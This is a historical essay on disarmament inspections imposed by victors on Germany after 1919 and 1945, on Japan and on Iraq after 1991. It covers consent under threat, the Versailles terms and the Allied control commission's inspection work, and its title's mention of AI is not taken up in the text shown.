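# Disarmament inspections imposed by victors: Germany, Japan, Iraq and the question of AI

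## What it means for victors to impose inspections

In an imposed inspection, foreign officials check a state's disarmament under terms that the state accepted because it had lost a war or faced force. After the First World War, Allied officers visited German barracks and arms factories for more than seven years to check that Germany was giving up most of its army. After the Second World War, the victors disarmed Germany and Japan completely, and West Germany later accepted foreign checks on the army that its new allies wanted it to build. After the Gulf War of 1991, in which an international coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

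Victors disarmed defeated enemies long before 1919. *Enforced Disarmament From the Napoleonic Campaigns to the Gulf War* (Towle, 1997) traces the practice through two centuries of peace conferences. Sending foreign officials to check that the enemy had disarmed had far less precedent. According to Fred Tanner (1992), who edited the United Nations study *From Versailles to Baghdad*, governments in the early twentieth century mostly regarded intrusive inspection as incompatible with national sovereignty.

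### The terms

The historian Richard Dean Burns explains in *Arms Control and Disarmament* that since the Hague peace conference of 1899 most diplomats have used "disarmament" for any effort to cut, cap or regulate arms, not only for the elimination of weapons. This broader sense suits the cases here, because Germany kept 100,000 soldiers after 1919 and Iraq kept its conventional army after 1991. Specialists in nuclear strategy adopted the newer term "arms control" in the early 1950s for cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely or less destructive. The term fits a dictated peace badly because it implies cooperation, and Tanner writes instead of post-war "armament control", whose measures are unilateral, coercive and often punitive.

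*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines verification as the gathering and analysis of information to judge whether a party is keeping an agreement. Monitoring, by instruments or people, supplies the information. In an on-site inspection, a team of inspectors visits a particular place for a limited time. Inspectors normally begin with a baseline declaration, the inspected state's first full account of what it holds, and compare later findings with it.

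According to UNIDIR, verification has three purposes: to detect violations, to deter them, and to let an honest state show that it is complying. The third matters a good deal to a defeated state, which gains from inspections only if a clean record ends them or the punishment that backs them.

Whether a state negotiated its obligations is a separate question from whether they bind both sides. Burns divides the methods of limiting arms into retributive, unilateral and reciprocal. Burns classes imposition by victors as retributive, along with extermination, such as Rome's destruction of Carthage. Negotiated agreements are reciprocal. United Nations members endorsed much the same norm in 1988, in principles under which verification rests on the parties' explicit consent and applies to them without discrimination.

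Reciprocity also limits how much access governments ask for. UNIDIR observes that each government would like to look deep into its rivals' affairs but can expect to do so only if it opens its own to the same degree. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union each sent inspectors to the other's missile sites for 13 years. Victors who will never host an inspection don't have this reason for restraint, and can demand as much access as they can afford, enforce and agree on among themselves.

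A one-sided obligation, which binds the inspected state but not its inspectors, can still be negotiated. States without nuclear weapons that sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 agree to place all their nuclear material under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five recognised nuclear powers have no such duty, although all of them have volunteered some civilian activities for inspection.

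A defeated state is rarely in a position to ask for return visits to the victors' sites, but states that still have bargaining power place some value on equal treatment. In 1992, after revelations about a secret Soviet biological weapons programme, Russia agreed to let British and American visitors into non-military sites to keep the matter out of the Security Council, but it insisted on return visits. Some took place, with results that UNIDIR calls not entirely satisfactory, and the process gradually ended.

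### When victors want inspection

Victors formally limit a loser's arms less often than the number of wars would suggest, and Tanner offers three explanations. Fighting itself disarms an enemy, so by the end of a war the victor may have destroyed or captured most of what it feared. Some wars are too small to give the winner the power or motive to impose limits. Britain, for example, won the Falklands War of 1982 but had neither the means nor much reason to cap Argentina's forces afterwards. Finally, a victor that annexes or occupies the whole country has no separate army left to control.

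Control appeals to victors when it can replace further fighting. In Tanner's account, this happens when a war ends before the victors have destroyed the loser's war machine and they do not want to occupy the whole country to do so. This was the case with Germany in November 1918. Its armies had lost, but they withdrew in good order and could still fight, the General Staff still functioned, and the industry of the Ruhr was undamaged and in German hands. Many people would have died in an Allied advance into Germany, where revolution was spreading.

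In 1991 the coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait but did not take Baghdad. Occupying Iraq would have gone beyond the Security Council resolution that authorised the war and would have alarmed other Arab states. The US government was also more afraid that Iraq would break up than that Saddam Hussein would rebuild his forces.

The account fits both wars closely, but Tanner drew it largely from them, so the fit is not an independent test. It also explains the opportunity better than the motive. Tanner's chapter on Versailles shows that disarming Germany was not an Allied war aim. Britain's prime minister, David Lloyd George, had campaigned on abolishing the conscript army and needed a harmless Germany before he could bring the troops home. President Woodrow Wilson spoke of a moral right to disarm Germany as a punishment. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the French commander, at first opposed disarmament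 because it would weaken the case for keeping large Allied forces in Germany. The inspectors sent to Germany therefore worked for governments that had never agreed on the purpose of inspection.

Tanner describes two further uses. Victors can supervise a defeated country's rearmament, which Tanner calls "re-armament control", and its value is more political than military. West Germany is the main example. Victors can also try to keep former enemies from allying again. After 1945, they barred Germany's and Japan's wartime partners from working with either country on armaments.

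Those partners had their own peace treaties, signed in 1947, which limited the forces of Italy, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Finland. A State Treaty of 1955 did the same for Austria. What happened to these limits depended heavily on what the victors later wanted. By the end of 1945, the Western Allies were supplying Italy's army with surplus equipment while still working out the treaty that would limit its size and weapons. Hungary flagrantly broke its limits because Moscow was preparing for war against Yugoslavia. Finland remained under some restrictions until 1990.

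Tanner (1993), in *Postwar Arms Control*, thought a clear victory was very unlikely to lead to a lasting arms agreement, because coercion is a poor basis for one. Tanner considered the prospects little better after a stalemate, although the two sides could reach workable arrangements for separating their armies if both accepted cooperative checks. Tanner hoped the growing number of peacetime arms treaties would improve the odds. More recently, Baev and Marsh (2024), in *Post-War Opportunities for Arms Control*, consider nuclear and conventional arms control between NATO and Russia after a hypothetical decisive Ukrainian victory.

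### Three kinds of defeat and five regimes

How a war ends determines whom the inspectors face. An armistice stops the fighting by agreement and lets the loser keep its government and army. The armistice of 11 November 1918 required Germany to hand over 5,000 guns, 25,000 machine guns, 3,000 trench mortars and 1,700 aircraft, but it placed no limit on rearmament. Germany delivered nearly all of this by January 1919. Some historians think this speed worried the Allies because it showed how much strength Germany still had.

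Germany and Japan surrendered unconditionally in 1945, which left them no terms to bargain over. The 1991 ceasefire left Iraq's government in place, as an armistice would, but disarmament was a condition from the start, and the United Nations would keep economic sanctions in force until Iraq complied.

| Regime | End of the war | Who governed the defeated state | What the limits covered | Who inspected | How long | How it ended |
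|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany after 1919 | Armistice, then the Treaty of Versailles | German government | Army of 100,000; small navy; no air force, tanks, submarines or chemical weapons | Inter-Allied commissions, including the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission (IMCC) for the army | September 1919 to January 1927 | Allies withdrew the inspectors despite known violations; Germany threw off the limits in the 1930s |
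| Germany after 1945 | Unconditional surrender | Four occupying powers, jointly through the Control Council | All armed forces and arms production; military research | The occupying powers | 1945 to 1955 in the west | The four powers fell out; West Germany gained sovereignty |
| Japan after 1945 | Surrender after an Allied ultimatum | Japanese government under an American supreme commander | All armed forces; some fields of research | American-led occupation authorities | 1945 to 1952 | Peace treaty without arms limits |
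| West Germany after 1954 | No new defeat; the occupation was ending | West German government | Manufacture of atomic, biological and chemical weapons; some heavy conventional arms | Agency for the Control of Armaments of the Western European Union | Mid-1950s to 1986 for conventional arms | Allies lifted the conventional limits by agreement |
| Iraq after 1991 | Ceasefire | Saddam Hussein's government | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons; missiles with ranges above 150 km | The UN commissions UNSCOM and then UNMOVIC; the IAEA for nuclear matters | 1991 to 1998; November 2002 to March 2003 | American-led invasion |

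### Where the definition strains

The Allies governed occupied Germany themselves, so there was no German government to inspect. In the *Allied Declaration Regarding the Defeat of Germany* (Allied Powers, 1945), issued on 5 June, the four occupiers found no central authority able to carry out their requirements and took over all powers of government, including those of town councils. A companion statement, *Control Machinery in Germany* (Allied governments, 1945), gave each commander supreme authority in one zone and required unanimity for decisions affecting the whole country. The Control Council (1945) announced its establishment to the German people by proclamation on 30 August.

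Scholars disagree about how to classify occupied Germany. Burns looks at who dictated the terms, and so groups those of 1919 and 1945 together as impositions by victors. Tanner sets occupied Germany apart, arguing that an occupier of the whole country needs no control regime, because no separate state remains to obey or evade the terms. Tanner's classification better fits the definition used here, since imposed inspection requires a state that can accept terms and can also cheat.

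But Tanner goes too far in concluding that occupation makes control unnecessary. The declaration of June 1945 ordered Germans to keep military laboratories, research institutions, patents and technical data intact and at the Allies' disposal, and in 1946 the Control Council made German research subject to licensing and inspection. Although occupation had removed the state that might have cheated, the scientists and their knowledge remained.

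In Japan the occupiers ruled through the existing government, so a national authority remained to receive orders, though it could not refuse them. The 1951 peace treaty set no limits on Japanese arms. Japan's restraint rested on its constitution, which renounced war and the maintenance of armed forces. Burns counts that constitution as a unilateral decision, and Tanner takes it as evidence that self-imposed limits can replace a victor's, provided they have constitutional force. "Unilateral" somewhat overstates Japan's independence, because American occupation officials wrote the first draft, but no foreign inspector was responsible for enforcing the constitution after 1952.

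West Germany is a borderline case for a different reason. After the Korean War broke out in 1950, Western governments wanted German soldiers for their common defence. At a nine-power conference in London in the autumn of 1954, the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, declared that the country would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons. Nobody had just defeated West Germany or was threatening it with force, but the occupying powers still held the sovereignty it wanted back, so the declaration was not wholly free. The resulting regime was also partly reciprocal, because the Agency for the Control of Armaments checked the arms levels of other members as well as the German renunciations.

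### What differs between the cases

Only Germany after 1919 and Iraq after 1991 meet every part of the definition. In both, a defeated government still ruled most or all of its territory, had obligations that its inspectors did not share, and had officials and soldiers who could hide things.

The inspections in Germany and Iraq differed in several ways. Versailles cut down a whole army, whereas the demands on Iraq concerned particular classes of weapon. German authorities had to destroy surplus arms themselves while Allied officers supervised; in Iraq, Tanner notes, United Nations inspectors carried out the disarmament. The Allies could respond to German defiance by occupying more territory or staying longer in the Rhineland, while Iraq faced sanctions and the threat of air attack. Inspectors in Germany answered to the victorious governments, and those in Iraq to the Security Council, which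 can bind a state whether or not it has signed anything. UNIDIR calls UNSCOM "a highly unusual example of international verification" because it combined a wide mandate, enforcement powers and a single defeated target.

Gentler final terms may help explain why the later German and Japanese disarmament regimes ended far more quietly, but much else had changed too. Both countries had suffered total defeat and years of occupation before those terms took effect. By the early 1950s, both had reason to fear the Soviet Union and want American protection, and their former enemies had begun to want them as allies. Germany in the 1920s and Iraq in the 1990s were not offered a comparable place among the states that inspected them, although Germany came closer to one after the Locarno treaties of 1925. The Allies withdrew their inspectors from Germany little more than a year later.

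## Consent under threat and the promise of general disarmament

Germany in 1919 and Iraq in 1991 both formally accepted the terms for foreign inspections, while protesting that they had no real choice. In both cases the victors described the loser's disarmament as a step towards wider disarmament, and the loser later called on them to follow through.

### How the Allies wrote Part V

Germany had some claim to reciprocal disarmament before it stopped fighting. In October 1918 it asked President Wilson for peace based on the Fourteen Points, which he had announced that January. The fourth point called for guarantees "given and taken" that states would reduce their arms to the lowest level consistent with domestic safety. The Allies accepted the Fourteen Points with reservations on other matters. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, conclude that both sides thereby committed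 themselves to disarm, although neither raised disarmament as a separate issue in the notes they exchanged.

At the Paris peace conference, disarmament became a duty for Germany alone. On 23 January 1919 Lloyd George proposed an immediate cut in German forces as a condition for renewing the armistice, with a plan for general reductions to follow through the League of Nations. Nobody was yet planning to disarm Germany permanently. Foch objected that Allied controllers "would only be allowed to see what the Germans wished them to see".

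Wilson disliked adding demands to the armistice if enforcing them might mean resuming the war. In early February he suggested that Germany voluntarily reduce its army in exchange for a smaller Allied occupation force and a looser naval blockade. Lloyd George submitted a resolution to that effect, but the French premier, Georges Clemenceau, refused to consider it. Italy's premier, Vittorio Orlando, wanted the Allies to give orders "in a loud tone of voice". According to Burns and Urquidi, the idea of negotiating German disarmament never came up again. On 12 February the leaders decided to draft permanent military terms for the peace treaty.

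From then on the Allies bargained only with one another. Britain wanted Germany to have a volunteer army and France wanted conscripts, each fearing a precedent for its own forces. Britain got the volunteer army and in return accepted French demands for a smaller one. According to Tanner, the proposed ceiling fell from 400,000 men to 200,000, then 140,000 and finally 100,000. Clemenceau refused to sign if the disarmament clauses had an end date. The Americans and British would not accept permanent inspectors, partly because the US Senate would never agree to keep officers in Germany indefinitely. They compromised on temporary commissions that could go anywhere in Germany, after which the League Council would have a lasting right to investigate by majority vote.

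The preamble to Part V seems to have been the idea of Maurice Hankey, the British Cabinet secretary, who worried that humiliating terms would drive Germany towards the Bolsheviks. In it, Germany undertook to observe the military clauses "in order to render possible the initiation of a general limitation of armaments" by all nations. In a memorandum that March, Lloyd George called it "idle" to impose permanent limits on Germany "unless we are prepared similarly to impose a limitation upon ourselves". He made an exception for the period before Germany proved it had given up its imperial ambitions.

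### Signature under ultimatum

The Allies handed the German delegation a finished draft at Versailles on 7 May 1919. Clemenceau told the delegates that they could comment only in writing and within a time limit, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *From April 20 to May 20* reported at the time. The head of the delegation, Count Ulrich von Brockdorff-Rantzau, asked why Germany had to adopt the League's Covenant before being invited to join. The Spectator called the Allied reply curt and reported that the Allies would allow no discussion of their right to insist on the terms.

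The delegation answered on 29 May. According to the notes in the Office of the Historian's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army (Art. 159 to 163)*, Germany would accept the basic ideas of Part V on three conditions: the League must admit it at once as an equal, other states must abolish conscription within two years, and only the League could supervise German disarmament. Tanner summarises the second condition more broadly, as reducing armaments as well as ending conscription, and the third as a refusal of all international supervision. The notes are more exact on the third condition, which ruled out inspection by Germany's former enemies but left open inspection by the League, where Germany would have a seat.

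The two sides were close on numbers. In *German Counter Proposals* (1919), the delegation's covering letter, Germany offered to disarm before anyone else and to cut its army to 100,000 men after a transition. It also offered to give up the warships that the Allies were prepared to leave it. The German government had almost nothing to bargain with, so its offer is weak evidence of what Germany would have done as a League member. But the offer does indicate that the dispute over Part V was more about the terms on which Germany would disarm than about the size of the army it would keep.

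The Allies refused the conditions on 16 June. They described their demands as "first steps" towards a general reduction of armaments, and argued that limitation should begin with the country they held responsible for the arms race. They wrote that "Germany must consent unconditionally to disarm in advance of the Allied and Associated Powers." But they relaxed the timetable, giving Germany until 31 March 1920 to reach 100,000 men, and said that the League might modify the limits once it had admitted Germany.

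They also threatened to invade. On 22 June the German National Assembly voted 237 to 138 to sign, on the understanding that the government would try to have the provisions on extraditing the Kaiser and other accused war criminals and on German responsibility for the war dropped. Neither provision concerned arms. Clemenceau gave Germany 24 hours to accept the whole treaty. In *Arnold Brecht on the Versailles Treaty* (1966), the civil servant who sent the German answer to Paris recalls that the Assembly decided "weakly and hesitantly", without a roll call, that the previous day's authorisation still applied. The government declared that it was yielding to overwhelming force and still considered the terms an unprecedented injustice. German delegates signed on 28 June.

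Germany could have refused and left the Allies to occupy and govern the country, as the industrialist Walther Rathenau recommended. Brecht later thought that the fear of occupation had perhaps been too great, since cooperation with German democrats might have developed sooner under occupation. But he acknowledged that cooperation after 1945 owed much to Soviet pressure and to what the Western powers had learned from their mistakes after 1918. He never reached a firm view of what the government should have done.

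### A ceasefire on conditions

Iraq's obligations came from Resolution 687, which the UN Security Council adopted on 3 April 1991 by twelve votes to one, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which empowers it to order measures against threats to the peace. Under Article 25, all members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives this duty priority over their obligations under other treaties. Iraq's disarmament therefore legally required no consent beyond what Iraq gave when it joined the United Nations in 1945.

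The Council still asked for Iraq's acceptance, and under paragraph 33 the formal ceasefire would begin once Iraq notified the United Nations of it. Iraq's foreign minister did so on 6 April in a long letter of protest. He denounced the resolution as an assault on Iraqi sovereignty, complained of a double standard in favour of Israel, and concluded that Iraq had no choice but to accept. The Council, like Clemenceau, wanted acceptance without conditions. Its president confirmed the ceasefire on 11 April, after Iraq's ambassador said the acceptance was unqualified.

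Iraq's acceptance of the ceasefire terms mattered more for the use of force than for disarmament. In March 2003 the American and British governments argued that Iraq had broken those terms, and that this revived the authority to use force that the UN Security Council had granted in November 1990. Many governments and international lawyers replied that only the Council could decide that the ceasefire was over.

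A Security Council decision is more impartial in form than a victors' treaty, since ten of the Council's fifteen members are elected. The difference was smaller in practice, because the United States, Britain and France had fought Iraq and could each veto any later resolution to relax the terms imposed on it, including the sanctions. Some lawyers also question whether the Council may impose indefinite limits on a UN member's weapons. No international court has ruled on this question in Iraq's case.

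### What the law says about duress

In 1919 international law gave Germany no way out of a treaty signed under threat. A treaty was void if someone had threatened the negotiators personally, because their signatures then did not express their state's will, but threats against the state itself did not void it. States could still lawfully go to war, and almost any peace treaty rests on a threat to resume fighting, so a legal system that permitted wars could hardly refuse to recognise the treaties that ended them.

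This reasoning lost its basis as states outlawed war. Governments renounced war as an instrument of policy in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, and the UN Charter of 1945 prohibits the threat or use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the Charter's principles. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the article, explained that it did not apply retroactively to peace treaties made under the older law, so Article 52 does not make Versailles void.

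Article 52 covers only unlawful force, and Article 75 leaves intact any obligation that an aggressor incurs through measures taken against it under the Charter. A state that starts a war and loses can therefore still be bound by terms it opposed. It is unclear how far this goes, because a right of self-defence may not extend to threatening a defeated enemy months after the attack has ended. The law also restricts economic pressure much less than force. A group of African, Asian and Latin American states wanted Article 52 to cover economic pressure, but the conference condemned such pressure in a separate declaration and left the article unchanged.

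Iraq could not rely on Article 52, because Resolution 687 is not a treaty and the Council itself had authorised the force behind it.

### Should coerced terms bind?

The classic argument that promises made under threat should bind is in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes held that a weaker prince who makes a disadvantageous peace out of fear must keep it, unless some new and just cause of fear arises. A losing state can end the fighting with a promise only if its promises count; otherwise the victor has to fight on until it occupies the whole country. The Allies in 1918 and the coalition in 1991 could stop before full occupation only if they thought Germany and Iraq would keep the terms.

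The obvious objection to enforcing promises made under threat is that domestic courts don't enforce promises made to a robber. Hobbes's answer was that fear invalidates a promise only where a law forbids enforcing it. For most of history, no such law existed between states. A better objection is that the argument for enforcement doesn't cover every demand a victor may make. It supports only terms that are needed to end a war and prevent its return, and disarmament qualifies more easily than, say, a forced confession of guilt.

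The argument also depends on self-interest, which can change. In June 1919 Germany was better off signing than being invaded. Once the Allies were no longer willing to invade, only a sense of obligation could keep Germany to the terms, and its government had signed them while telling its citizens that the terms were unjust.

Another argument is that an aggressor should not benefit from complaining about pressure it brought on itself. This works well for Iraq, which had invaded and annexed Kuwait. The Security Council condemned the invasion on the day it began. For Germany, the argument depended on a finding of guilt by the countries that had just fought it. The German delegation had asked for a neutral commission with access to the archives of all the belligerents, but the Allies did not agree.

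### The promise to Germany

German governments gradually found that accusing the Allies of breaking their side of a bargain was more effective than complaining of duress. The two claims are in tension, because anyone who demands that the other side keep a bargain treats it as valid.

How far the bargain bound the Allies is open to dispute. The preamble to Part V commits only Germany, and mentions general limitation only as the purpose, without a deadline or a figure. Lawyers normally use a preamble to interpret the clauses after it and seldom find duties in the preamble itself. Article 8 of the League Covenant, part of the same treaty, went somewhat further. League members recognised that peace required reducing arms "to the lowest point consistent with national safety" and told the Council to draw up plans, but each government could decide whether to adopt them. Tanner notes that supporters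 of general disarmament tried to read the preamble as a binding mandate to negotiate, and that similar preambles have caused the same kind of dispute since 1945.

Germany had a stronger case when it combined the preamble with Article 8, the exchange of notes before the armistice and the Allied reply of June 1919. Together these created a duty to make a serious attempt at general reductions. They did not oblige any other country to cut its army to 100,000 men, or entitle Germany to rearm if the attempt failed. Germany had also promised to observe the disarmament clauses "strictly" and had not done so.

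Tanner blames the failure of the 1920s largely on France, whose "dogmatic" insistence on security before disarmament for a decade held up the League's efforts to begin negotiations. This is a little harsh, because in 1919 France gave up its plan to detach the Rhineland from Germany in exchange for American and British guarantees of military help, and both guarantees lapsed when the US Senate failed to approve the American one.

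A world disarmament conference finally met at Geneva in February 1932. Summaries of American telegrams in the Office of the Historian's *List of Papers* cover the German claim during the first months. On 18 February, Germany proposed one system of disarmament that would apply equally to every country. In April the Americans proposed abolishing "aggressive" weapons, by which they meant tanks, poison gas and mobile guns above 155 mm. Under this plan, the great powers would have given up much of what Versailles had already taken from Germany. The French delegate attacked it the next day. After talks with the delegations, the US secretary of state, Henry Stimson, concluded that France would reduce nothing until it got some satisfaction on security. The US War Department was itself "unalterably opposed" to any limit on coastal guns.

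In the summer of 1932 Germany stopped taking part in the disarmament conference. Newspaper reports from that September in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, describe a German memorandum that accepted disarmament along the lines of Versailles, but only on the basis of equal rights. On 11 December the United States, Britain, France and Italy granted Germany equal status in armaments to bring it back to the conference, according to Weimarer Republik's chronology *December 1932*. France held out until the last minute. The declaration promised equality within a system that would give all nations security, so France could still insist that the system come first.

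The declaration also did not settle what equality meant in practice. The Manawatu Times' *German Equality* (1932) predicted that Germany would press the others to disarm to its level and claim the freedom to rearm if they refused. On 27 January 1933 Chancellor Kurt von Schleicher announced Germany's return to Geneva. The Hawera Star's *Condition by Germany* (1933) reported that he ruled out signing anything that distinguished between the rights of victors and vanquished. Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January.

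Hitler's government continued to make this argument, but on 14 October 1933 it announced that Germany was leaving both the disarmament conference and the League. In *Die Verhandlungen über Abrüstung und Gleichberechtigung seit dem 14. Oktober 1933*, Schwendemann (1934) called this a decisive break in the negotiations over disarmament and equality. In March 1935 the German government announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions. The League Council condemned this as a breach of the treaty, with only Denmark abstaining. Germany rejected the resolution as "an attempt at a new discrimination", according to the Office of the Historian.

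### Paragraph 14 and the Middle East

Resolution 687 is carefully worded. The Council "decides" that Iraq shall accept the destruction of its weapons, and "invites" it to ratify the treaty against biological weapons. In paragraph 14 it merely "takes note" that Iraq's disarmament represents steps towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction and the missiles to deliver them, and towards a global ban on chemical weapons. That wording creates no legal duty for anyone. Paragraph 14 is weaker than the Versailles preamble in that no earlier agreement comparable to the armistice notes supported it. Iraq still cited it for years as proof of a double standard.

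A global ban on chemical weapons came soon after the Gulf War, though states had been negotiating it since before the war. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in 1997. Iraq joined in 2009. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt has done neither.

The proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction does not exist. In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty called for one as part of the deal that extended the treaty indefinitely. In 2010 they agreed to hold a conference on it in 2012, but the conference never took place. The UN General Assembly then set up a series of conferences, which began in November 2019. Israel, the only state in the region widely believed to have nuclear weapons, has not attended. Arab governments generally want Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as part of building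 the zone, while Israel wants peace and recognition from its neighbours first, much as France wanted security before it would disarm.

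## Access anywhere: Allied inspection of Germany, 1920–1927

Under Article 205 of the Treaty of Versailles, Allied inspectors could go to "any point whatever in German territory" as often as they thought desirable. Germany had no right to refuse a visit, and it had to pay the inspectors' expenses and give them any documents they considered necessary. In seven years the inspectors made tens of thousands of visits and watched Germans destroy millions of weapons. But they never established how many weapons Germany had at the start, and when German officials turned them away, the inspectors could only complain to their own governments.

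### What the inspectors could do

The treaty created separate commissions for the army, the navy and the air force. The IMCC covered the army and the arms industry and was the last to leave. The Office of the Historian's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control* reproduces the articles that set out the commissions' powers, with official notes. IMCC officers received German lists of depots, fortress guns and arms factories, took delivery of surplus weapons at places they chose, and supervised their destruction. The German government had to supply the labour and materials for this work. A small commission could therefore disarm a large army, but its pace depended on the cooperation of German officials.

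According to the Office of the Historian, the upkeep of the IMCC cost Germany 21.8 million gold marks, and the other two commissions cost about 7 million more. Tanner puts the total at over 38 million by 1924. The lower figure comes from the reparations accounts, and the higher one may include expenses outside them.

Although the inspectors had broad access, Article 203 made them responsible only for clauses with a time limit. Burns and Urquidi count 23 such limits, which cover about half of the conditions in Part V. The permanent bans, such as those on importing arms and on making tanks or poison gas, had no deadline, and it was unclear who should check them. The clause on conscription had no deadline either, so the Allies had a weak legal case when they complained in early 1920 that Germany had not yet abolished conscription.

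The word "control" in the commissions' title is also misleading in English. The French *contrôle* means checking or auditing, which is what the IMCC did. If it found a violation or met obstruction, it had to ask higher Allied bodies to apply diplomatic pressure or sanctions.

### The chain of command

The heads of the Allied governments, meeting as the Supreme Council, made the major decisions. Below them, the Conference of Ambassadors met weekly in Paris to oversee how Germany carried out the treaty. Marshal Foch's military committee at Versailles advised the ambassadors and coordinated the inspections. The Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control (IMCC) had its headquarters in Berlin under a French general, Charles Nollet, and worked through three subcommissions. One checked the number of soldiers, another dealt with weapons and factories, and the third oversaw the dismantling of fortifications.

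This hierarchy did not work well. Foch's committee consistently took the French government's view and was often at odds with officers in Germany, who competed with it for the ambassadors' attention. The German government tried to bypass the IMCC by dealing directly with the ambassadors, until the Allies stopped this in 1922.

France also had the most votes on the IMCC's council, which at first decided by majority. After the US Senate rejected the treaty, French officers took over the posts intended for Americans. Tanner gives France four of nine votes in one place and three of eight in another, with two for Britain and one each for Belgium, Italy and Japan in both counts. France and Belgium together would have had a majority under the first count but only half the votes under the second.

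In 1923 the Conference of Ambassadors changed the rule to unanimity, which gave British officers a veto. Tanner reports that the IMCC's work slowed considerably afterwards. But by then the French occupation of the Ruhr had almost halted inspections, so it is hard to tell how much difference the veto made.

### From declaration to destruction

In a typical case, Germany first declared what a depot or factory held. Allied officers then visited the site, normally with a German liaison officer, and compared what they saw with the declaration and with the treaty's tables of permitted weapons. The Germans took anything above the permitted amount to a collection point, where they broke it up or melted it down while an Allied officer watched.

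Factories took longer. Only those the Allies approved could go on making arms for the small army Germany was allowed, and the rest had to close or convert to civil production. *Disarming Germany* (1925), an article in New Zealand's Patea & Waverley Press, relays an account by Brigadier-General J. H. Morgan, a British member of the IMCC, who put the number of munitions factories at 7,000. At the Krupp works in Essen, the inspectors had thousands of gauges destroyed and had gun tubes melted in the company's own furnaces. A crane with an electromagnet lifted a ten-ton steel ball and dropped it on heavy machines to smash them.

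Many companies had switched their machines to civil goods, or pretended to, before the inspectors arrived. Cartridge presses made kitchen utensils, and a plant at Spandau made bath taps with its fuse-making machinery. Morgan acknowledged that the IMCC could not scrap all such equipment "without destroying German industry", and thought that most of it could go back to war work at very short notice.

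The newspaper was openly hostile to Germany, and Morgan wanted the Allies to be firmer. But General Francis Bingham, who led the armaments subcommission and generally took a kinder view of the Germans, found the same difficulty with rifles. Burns and Urquidi report that his officers ruled on which rifles were sporting and which were military, although the machinery for making them was practically identical. Krupp did not begin demolishing its large gun-making plants until October 1925.

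Such equipment is now called dual use, because it serves civil and military ends. The treaty required Germany to surrender surplus "war material" but did not define it. Morgan asked whether the term included a field kitchen, an ambulance, a lorry or an unbored ingot of gun steel. The ambassadors left such questions to the IMCC, whose officers decided case by case. In August 1921, Foch's committee was still listing wagons and field bakeries among the items Germany had failed to deliver in full.

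### The missing baseline

The treaty came into force in January 1920, more than six months after Germany signed it, mainly because the Allies were waiting to see what the United States would do. Some trial inspections had begun in September 1919 at the request of the German government, which hoped to finish disarmament within three months. But most of the German army had gone home with no inspectors present. Civilians had acquired hundreds of thousands of weapons, and German officials said they had destroyed many others.

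The IMCC therefore had no reliable baseline declaration. In September 1922 the Allies were still asking Germany for statistics on the war material it had possessed at the armistice. Without these figures, the inspectors could not draw up a material balance, which compares everything made or imported with everything used, destroyed or found. They could count the rifles Germany surrendered but could not calculate how many were missing.

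The IMCC paid informers. According to a secret report quoted by Tanner, an informer could receive up to 2.5 per cent of the value of a find, capped at 10,000 marks, but only if the inspectors discovered something. The money came from funds the German government had advanced the IMCC for allowances.

Tanner adds that the IMCC claimed to have received 20 million denunciations, a figure that is almost certainly a mistake. Germany had just over 60 million people, so this would mean about one for every three inhabitants and roughly 600 for every inspection visit.

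Some inspectors also stayed in the most important factories. The German government objected that Article 205 did not allow a permanent presence in private companies. The objection had some basis in the text, which let inspectors visit as often as they liked but did not clearly let them stay. Foch overruled the objection, and the IMCC stationed eight officers in Essen.

### Obstruction and attacks

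German liaison officers were supposed to help with visits, but often hindered them. According to Burns and Urquidi, some failed to turn up, which gave the German officer in charge of a site an excuse to refuse entry. Others said they needed permission from their superiors, or delayed visits by warning that a crowd might attack the inspectors. The naval commission complained of obstruction in the spring of 1920, noted an improvement in June, and reported by January 1921 that the destruction of war material had almost stopped again.

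Violence was less common. Morgan recalled stones and hot soup thrown from barracks, and revolver shots that narrowly missed officers. He also recalled that police at Stettin threw two officers down the steps of the police barracks they had come to inspect. In October and November 1922, crowds stoned Allied vehicles at Ingolstadt and Passau, and the Allies made Germany pay £50,000. Tanner places these attacks in 1924, but his source, Burns and Urquidi, gives the 1922 dates. Bingham described the two incidents as exceptional and said that the work overall had gone smoothly, to the credit of both sides.

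### What the inspectors achieved

In July 1922 the British government told Parliament that, by the IMCC's latest count, Germany had surrendered 33,484 guns and barrels, 87,377 machine guns and nearly 4.4 million rifles and carbines. More than 99 per cent of each had been destroyed (Hansard, 1922). The Germans had also destroyed 6,051 unfinished guns before the inspectors arrived, and the IMCC had checked the records.

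Tanner uses higher figures from the *New York Times* of May 1922, including 5.9 million rifles and carbines and 104,000 machine guns. The newspaper also reported 35.7 million shells and mines. The IMCC's totals for rifles and machine guns are safer to use because the commission did the counting itself, and its totals are lower even though they are more recent. The newspaper may have included weapons that Germans destroyed before anyone could check.

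Britain's war secretary called Germany "effectively disarmed" in war material and said that the IMCC was staying on for matters such as the reorganisation of the police (Hansard, 1922). A day later, the IMCC told the British government that it had achieved far more than its members had thought possible, and that extremist groups could have hidden only a negligible number of guns and rifles.

Without a baseline, the claim about hidden weapons was a judgement rather than a calculation. Hansard (1922) also records a member of Parliament asking that May about a reported trick at Stuttgart. Inspectors had supposedly watched the destruction of a pile of rifles in which a layer of German ones covered old British and Russian ones, and later found 2,000 German rifles in a railway truck. The question does not prove that this happened, but inspectors who supervise destruction do have to check what is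 in the pile.

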